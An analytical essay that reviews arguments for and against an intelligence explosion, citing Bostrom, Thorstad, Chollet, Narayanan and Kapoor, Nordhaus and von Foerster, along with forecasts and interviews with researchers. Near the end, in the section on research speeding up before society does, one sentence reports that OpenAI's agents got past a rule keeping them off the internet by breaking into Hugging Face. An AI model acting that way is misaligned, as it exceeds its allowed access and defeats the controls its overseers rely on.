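Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. As Thorstad sets it out, intelligence improves at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of intelligence takes.

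The equation itself is close to a definition. The forecast comes from assumptions about how effort and resistance change as the system becomes more intelligent:

| Design effort | Resistance to improvement | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Steady, the same amount each year |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Rises in proportion to intelligence | Steady, the same amount each year |
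| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Constant | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Finite-time singularity |

In Bostrom's most dramatic case, which uses the assumptions in the last row, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a version in which human designers also keep working and at first contribute as much effort as the machine. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. He thinks a takeoff would very likely be one or the other.

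Bostrom suggests five reasons why resistance might stay low. Developers could quickly streamline the first software copy of a brain, a system could absorb a huge library, or it could move to more or faster hardware. A single clever insight might also supply the last missing piece of software, or a system might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself. Thorstad accepts that the first three could happen but doubts that any would keep resistance low for long. He regards the other two as restatements of the hope that an explosion will occur. Experience since 2014 supports Thorstad about libraries, at least. Developers have trained models on enormous collections of text, and the models improved a great deal, but none suddenly became superintelligent.

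Thorstad's more damaging criticism concerns the falling resistance in the table's last row. Bostrom justified it by supposing that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's Law and software advances. But by one economic estimate, keeping Moore's Law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so resistance was rising, at least for hardware. This defeats Bostrom's case for the 18-month curve, though the equation is still useful for organizing the question.

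### Why the argument now seems to apply to real systems

Today's advocates put more weight on design effort than on falling resistance. The number of human researchers grows slowly because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Once a company has an AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies at once as its chips allow, and the copies don't need sleep. Chan and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate roughly 20 million researcher-equivalents for OpenAI alone. AI systems can also read and write much faster than people, although experiments take them just as long.

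*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the hypothesis against Thorstad and other recent critics. Its model assumes by default that doubling the computing power available for AI researchers doubles the number of researchers. In an online discussion, a reader objected that copies of a single system, unlike different people, all start with the same ideas and training. One author replied that a company hiring a thousand more engineers has to accept less and less talented ones, whereas a thousand copies of Ava, an imaginary talented engineer, would all be as good as she is and could learn different things afterwards. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which nobody noticed her blind spots.

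I think both are partly right. Copies are very useful when a company has many separate experiments to program and run, and much less useful when they are all stuck on the same problem for the same reason. A company could reduce this problem by training several different models, but it would have to divide its chips among them. Even if a million copies were worth much less than a million independent researchers, the workforce would still be far larger than any that people could form.

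*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop as a research arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a lone program that rewrites its own code. The key condition is that improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement. A rising share of AI-written code doesn't by itself show that this is happening.

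### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad criticizes Chalmers and Bostrom and also offers his own arguments against the forecast. He argues against a demanding version, in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence.

Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence, because it is an extraordinary claim and most rapid growth eventually levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations expects a plateau of about 11 billion. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they think is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also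 concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. These arguments successfully defend the weak version, but anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence within months still needs to provide the evidence Thorstad asks for.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad adds that replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem. His critics can accept all of this and still argue that an explosion is possible, because in an AI loop each discovery also enlarges the research workforce. Progress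 accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use an economic model in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to show how automating research tasks can offset diminishing returns. Harder ideas therefore don't rule out an explosion, and the outcome depends on the value of r.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine become instantaneous, the whole is still only ten times faster. Mines, power plants and chip factories take time to build. The usual reply is that a software intelligence explosion needs no new factories. It would still need time for training runs and large experiments. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into one year. Thorstad's objection makes a takeoff within days look very unlikely, but a takeoff over a year or two is still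 quite possible.

The fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates too much heat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers rightly replies that physical limits mean growth must stop somewhere, but don't show that it will stop before superintelligence. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same transistors.

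Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips have about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

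This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from hardware growth. It is a weaker argument against the forecast itself, because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A "linear" gain in rating can therefore take a program from losing every game against the world champion to winning every game. Chalmers, arguing for an intelligence explosion, admitted that his argument would fail on some measures of intelligence. For policy, whether AI becomes better than the best human researchers matters more than how many "times" more intelligent it is.

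### Chollet and the surroundings of a mind

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked the idea of intelligence behind Good's argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain solves problems as part of a body, an upbringing, a language and a civilization full of tools and books. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon run into their limits, so a machine couldn't make itself vastly more capable just by redesigning its own "brain". He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet has progressed at a roughly steady rate despite exponential growth in resources. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) lists him among the critics who think that such constraints, or diminishing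 returns, will prevent a rapid explosion.

The best reply starts from his main premise. An AI system working inside an AI company has the surroundings that make human researchers productive, including the code, the records of past experiments and the chips. If the self-improvement loop includes all of these, they improve along with the AI. The comparison with science is also inexact, because scientists have never been able to manufacture more scientists.

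That answers the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet's point still matters for how fast an explosion would be and how many fields it would reach. Code can improve in an afternoon, but chips and laboratories take longer. An AI that became brilliant at AI research might also remain ordinary at biology until someone gave it a laboratory and time for experiments.

### What 25 researchers thought in 2025

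Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed and spoke with 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had previously worked there, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found some through papers on self-improvement, some through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

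The most quoted result is that 20 of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. A person could agree with this judgment about danger while thinking an intelligence explosion fairly unlikely. In 18 interviews, participants said that automation would make other AI risks worse by speeding everything up.

Opinion on the forecast itself was more divided. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 were somewhat skeptical of explosive growth for technical reasons. Eleven discussed limits on compute, and five discussed limits on data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce an idea that changed the field, partly because even experts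 can't tell in advance which ideas will do so.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. One academic said that skepticism was part of academic culture, and another participant said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics said that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that strong believers tend to leave academia for the companies.

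The sample was small and not random, and people with no interest in the subject presumably ignored the invitation, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Some of the counts are also rough. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to help sort participants' positions. In the abstract, they write that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to keep their best research systems internal, but in the results they give the figure as half of the 20 who answered clearly. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the counts. They also took place before the advances of 2026, which changed some minds.

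### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a popular podcast, publicly changed his forecast on November 13, 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He expects the resulting burst of progress to produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though the usual definition sets a higher bar.

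He cites reports that AI already speeds up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but progress in mathematics seems to have impressed him most. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, one performed at the gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask profound new questions in mathematics, as opposed to proving things. Patel answers that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability. He also argues that AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof without new concepts may disappoint them, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that work and are happy to find them by trying one combination of known ideas after another. His example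 is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

This is a good answer to the interviewees who doubted that AI could have original research ideas, since it suggests that much progress doesn't depend on such ideas. The comparison with mathematics is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, but a new training method may work in a small test and then fail in a large model, and only an expensive training run will reveal the failure. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal without advancing as suddenly as mathematics did.

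Patel still thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. He repeated this long-standing view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later.

Other forecasters' estimates vary widely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%.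 Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he agreed with Kokotajlo that even a 20% chance is high enough for society to need a plan.

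## The case that AI will change the world gradually

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less about where AI is heading than about how soon it will get there. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each claim behind the forecast of imminent superintelligence combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Gradualists accept much of the view about direction but reject the one about speed and scale. Some expect AI to outdo people at almost everything, but gradually or later than Kokotajlo fears. Others think society will take decades to absorb AI however fast the technology improves.

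### Altman's smooth curve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known account of a smooth transition in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. He writes that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence, but that so far this has been much less weird than one would expect. He thinks people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy become wildly abundant.

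He has two reasons for expecting the change to feel manageable. One is that people get used to things. People who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. The other is that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of anything that doubles every year, so the impression that progress is about to shoot upward is not evidence of a sudden break in the trend.

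But growth can be smooth without being gradual. The curve y = 1/(T − t) is smooth at every moment before T, yet it rises without limit as T approaches. Altman's own account doesn't fit a single exponential. He calls AI's present help with research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagines doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. He adds that robots might one day build more robots, chip factories and data centers. If any of this happened, the growth rate itself would jump, and people's success in adapting to the old rate would be weak evidence that they could adapt to the new one.

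Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to reassure readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does want developers to solve the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and only then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The gentle outcome therefore depends on solving alignment in time, and he gives no argument that anyone will.

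Altman's technical forecasts have been more accurate. He expected systems that could find novel insights to arrive in 2026, and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem that year. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence.

### Erdil's longer wait

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, is a gradualist of another kind. He doubts that a software intelligence explosion is coming soon, but he doesn't argue that one would be gentle. In the debate that Patel hosted, he said this doubt was his main difference from Kokotajlo. To produce something like ten years of progress in six months, the feedback loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzled out, with no extra chips and little new real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is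 too weak to give this a high probability, and he put it at 10–20% over the next three years.

Kokotajlo replied that AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for far more data than a person, will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research. He thinks this automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He assumes that automated research will go much faster even without more chips or data. Erdil doubts this, so the two can draw different conclusions from the same model's flaws.

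Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means he sees an even chance of it happening sooner, so even on his forecast governments may not have a quiet decade. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas, about three decades away. If he meant much the same thing by both terms, he has brought his estimate forward by some fifteen years in less than two years. He also predicted that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed, both of which will be easy to check.

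### AI as a normal technology

The second version comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that its effects will depend on how institutions take it up, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

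They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them with software engineering:

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models that can write code | Research, including slow or costly experiments |
| Products | Coding agents | Turning a capable model into something useful and dependable |
| Early adoption | Engineers learning to work with agents | How fast people learn and change their habits |
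| Adaptation | Perhaps custom software for every team | Changes to organizations, professions and laws |

The last stage is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old belts and gears, and they gained little. The larger benefit came from sending power to wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the factory around an assembly line. That took about 40 years, because it also required new labor laws and new ways to hire and train workers.

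In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Later events made that example less helpful to their case. GPT-5 chose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This supports their distinction between models and products, but it also shows that a company can remove some barriers with one update. Other barriers are much harder to remove. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

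Their argument allows for continued progress in AI. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Record scores in mathematics therefore don't refute it. A fair test would have to measure how quickly workplaces and institutions change.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its design. A new medical treatment often needs trials that last 10–15 years and involve thousands of people. No mind could precisely forecast the weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow too fast.

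They apply the same reasoning to people. Someone from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, though our brains are no better than theirs. We have more knowledge and better tools, and AI is one of those tools. So they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and think those people can stay ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their argument had never relied on biology, and that the limit comes from how unpredictable the events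 are.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about elections. It is harder to extend to AI research or hacking, where more thinking clearly produces better results. The comparison also becomes less informative as people's tools improve. If a person with an AI adviser does only slightly better than the same AI alone, almost all of the ability may come from the AI.

### Resilience instead of restriction

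Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with job losses, but it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument about jobs but thought the dangers might justify extraordinary rules on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that an attacker can skip slow organizational change, so their case on safety depends on whether defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do.

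They prefer a policy of resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. For cyberattacks, this means paying people who find security flaws, and using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous supplies. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

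They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Keeping AI capabilities restricted would take ever stricter controls, such as licenses for new models and limits on publishing research. If a cheaper training method let developers get around these controls, a society that had relied on them would have no other defense.

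The paper's main historical example is software that finds security flaws automatically. These programs have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them and had the advantage of full access to their own systems. The paper acknowledges that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

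Resilience also takes time to build, because legislatures must fund it and many agencies must cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government is bad at this kind of coordination. Even a few months' delay in releasing a model could therefore be valuable, and they accept that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. They also regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. Chan and colleagues recommend many of the same defenses, so the two sides disagree mainly over whether governments should also build the means to slow development.

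### Their answers to the progress of 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. He took that possibility seriously but denied that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, superintelligence or a transformed economy. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. That would be a far smaller achievement than replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community.

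He also gave evidence on why firms adopt AI agents slowly. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, which is very useful, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Narayanan's team measured this consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply during that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He also estimated that writing and debugging code had been only about a third of a software engineer's job. If AI made that third instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast.

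A more direct test followed in August. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course, and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

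Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures, such as leaving money unspent, look easier to fix than a lack of scientific judgment. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. For now, the test is better evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 than of what will limit the next generation.

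In September, Anthropic published figures showing that AI was leading a growing share of its research tasks. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion. Even if AI did every task that someone could specify, people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He welcomed this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He wrote that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that control and is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence or thresholds of compute or harm. This position goes further than the 2025 essay, which warned against drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence.

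In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in November. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. But they list the prospects for recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay barely discussed, among the subjects on which society needs better evidence.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

If AI were about to transform the economy, some sign of it might appear in economic statistics. William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

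In his model, whether growth speeds up depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as labor. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. If firms respond by using over 1% more computing per worker, the "elasticity of substitution" is above 1, and computing takes a growing share of spending. Growth then speeds up as the economy comes to consist mostly of information technology that produces more information technology. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop adding to it.

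Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25, and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages soared too, even though nearly all income went to the owners of capital. The growth rate itself rises only exponentially, so this is not a finite-time singularity.

The January 2017 version of the paper applies six tests to US data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015:

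| What the test measures | Sign of a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labor | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Acceleration | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of national income | A rising share | Passed: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | An accelerating rise | Failed: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
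| Information technology's share of all capital | A rising share | Passed, though computers themselves had lost ground |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | Rapid growth outside information technology | Failed: no broad rise |

Even the two passing tests pointed to a distant date. In the simulation, growth reaches 20% when capital's share of income is about 80%. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and found that the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other passing test gave a date more than a century away. He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest. A shift toward those goods would raise overall growth.

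These results are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic takeoff by the mid-2010s. The dates are much weaker evidence, because Nordhaus got them by extending past trends, and a singularity is by definition a break in such trends. He also noted that the elasticity need not stay constant. Going from two pilots to one doubles labor productivity, but going from one to none makes it infinite. AI that could replace whole jobs might therefore change the elasticity, which the first test measures.

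According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson found in May 2026 that US economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. These figures fit the gradual view but are only a rough update, because overall growth is not the same as productivity growth and unemployment was not one of Nordhaus's tests.

### When research speeds up before society does

The main reply to these arguments is that AI research could accelerate before the rest of society adopts anything, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the same day. This acceleration would not appear in national statistics until much later, but there are already signs of it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast over a year as they had before, mostly because of AI assistance.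 METR considered the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic had commissioned the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has bottlenecks too, including compute, real-world data and the poor judgment that agents showed in the August test. Like Thorstad, they point out that the slowest parts of a process limit its speed. They expect fast progress on work whose results a computer can check, such as making models cheaper to run, but not a broad explosion.

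Other skeptics point to rising costs. In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argued against an imminent takeoff. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Naam saw no acceleration in AI progress yet and expected each further gain to need much more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded in November that progress had accelerated, but that each step was costing more than the last. If much of the speedup came from higher spending rather than cleverness, it will fade when spending stops growing.

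Even if the research bottlenecks give way, Narayanan and Kapoor could still rely on their argument about power, because a brilliant system inside a company can't finish a ten-year drug trial in a month. This is a strong answer for the economy as a whole but a weaker one for danger, since by their own account attackers don't have to wait for slow institutions. Altman's version has less support, because he expects the research itself to speed up and relies on people to adapt.

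Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the systems. The "should be" matters because some of these limits hold by themselves and others only if people maintain them. However intelligent a system is, it won't be able to predict the weather a year ahead. But a rule that agents must stay off the internet has to be enforced, and OpenAI's agents got past such a rule when they broke into Hugging Face. In a note to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

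## The case that the singularity is a metaphor or a myth

Gradualists and believers in an intelligence explosion disagree about how fast technology will advance. Other critics doubt that the singularity is a real forecast. They argue that the mathematical term "singularity" has misled people, that the idea is a religious story told in technical language, that it helps companies raise money, or that it describes something that happened long ago.

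### The infinite population of November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian cyberneticist at the University of Illinois, forecast in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Thorstad mentions the forecast as a warning about rapid growth. It also closely resembles Good's argument, because both depend on the same kind of feedback.

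Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that it does the opposite for humans, who can communicate and cooperate. More people means more inventors, whose technology supports still more people, so the growth rate rises with the size of the population. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

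N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the simple curve 1/(T − t), and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains.

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
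| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the formula slightly underestimated world population. Umpleby, who collects papers on the forecast, published one in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that this was still true in 1994. But growth had already fallen behind the formula by 1980, when the formula required 2.1% a year and the real rate was only about 1.8%. The total stayed above the curve for another decade or so because it was already ahead when growth slowed.

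The mathematical objection to the singularity is that when a formula gives an infinite value for something real, the formula has failed. The forecaster Theodore Modis reports that scientists at the BBC wanted to keep the word "singularity" for mathematical functions and events such as the Big Bang. Some advocates seem to have meant the infinity literally. *Against The Singularity* quotes one who followed the speed explosion, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, to "Singularity". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), a critic, also gets the mathematics wrong when he presents the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* as the logical conclusion of exponential growth, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

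Most advocates, including Kurzweil and Chan and colleagues, make arguments that don't depend on a literal infinity. According to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), von Foerster was joking about the date but serious that a doubling time heading toward zero meant some fundamental change had to come. He was right, but his formula couldn't show that the change would be mostly smaller families rather than, say, famine.

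The formula also poorly predicted when the change would come. The original paper gave the date to within about five and a half years, but *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a version with doomsday around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well. Models of AI research in which r is above 1 have the same weakness, so the month they reach infinity is not a useful prediction. They could still correctly predict a great deal of change before they fail, as von Foerster's curve did. The world's population nearly doubled after 1960 before it fell below that curve.

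### What the "self" in self-improvement is

The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead people too. In November 2026, the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" is. He compared a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker, making the signal grow louder and turn into noise. He shared the worry about a "groupthink factory", because copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

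Salvaggio also explained why progress in code and mathematics might not carry over to the rest of research. Much of that progress comes from training models on problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the kind of text that led to correct ones. The choice of a research question can't be checked against a correct answer in this way. His main evidence was the experiment in which agents failed to produce acceptable AI papers.

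He drew on Chen, Wang and Qu's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. Nearly all of them study "bounded" self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a software test, and people audit the outcome. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard it uses to judge improvement. The survey found that self-improvement works best where the check is most reliable. When language models revise literary translations, for example, the style improves more than the accuracy. But Chen and colleagues can see only what the leading companies publish, and those companies probably have the most advanced self-improvement loops.

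*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports one reply, that the loop doesn't need a single self. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" form, in which AIs replace human researchers and build better AI, from a "hard" form, in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The easy form would be enough for Good's intelligence explosion. It also differs from Salvaggio's microphone because each experiment brings in information the model didn't have, though his worry about sameness still applies.

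Researchers can check what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to in a particular case. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) sorts studies by whether the loop changes the system running it, such as its weights or memory, or only a separate target. It also records whether each study compared its loop with an ordinary method given the same budget. Lawmakers would need a similar distinction to regulate self-improvement without regulating all AI development. Krystal Jackson takes up this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organization.

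### The shape of a prophecy

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported von Foerster's forecast and assured readers that the professor had reached it by equations and not "as a mystic does". Several critics of the singularity think that its advocates combine equations with mysticism.

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made an early version of this case. He described a creed among his colleagues that he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers believed that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and that people are nothing more than such patterns. They also had a doctrine about the end of the world, in which computers would overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020, and being human would become impossible or unrecognizable. Lanier concluded that AI was better understood as a belief system than as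 a technology.

He also had technical objections, which he asked readers to judge separately. He argued that software grew slower and more bloated even as hardware improved. His old laptop had indexed its files in an hour, while a new, much faster one needed all night. He added that in every system he knew, the parts that could change quickly could not change much. His example was germs, which soon evolve resistance to a drug but take a very long time to evolve into owls.

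The cataclysm supposedly due in 2020 didn't happen, but Lanier's pessimism about software has also held up poorly. He saw no evidence that people could write a program capable of starting a self-improvement loop. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code. So software has become much better at producing software, though this doesn't prove that a runaway loop has begun.

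In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies professor Robert Geraci (2008) develops the religious comparison in more detail. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men are frustrated by mortal bodies and slow brains, expect intelligence to spread through the universe, and hope that people will take part by uploading their minds into machines.

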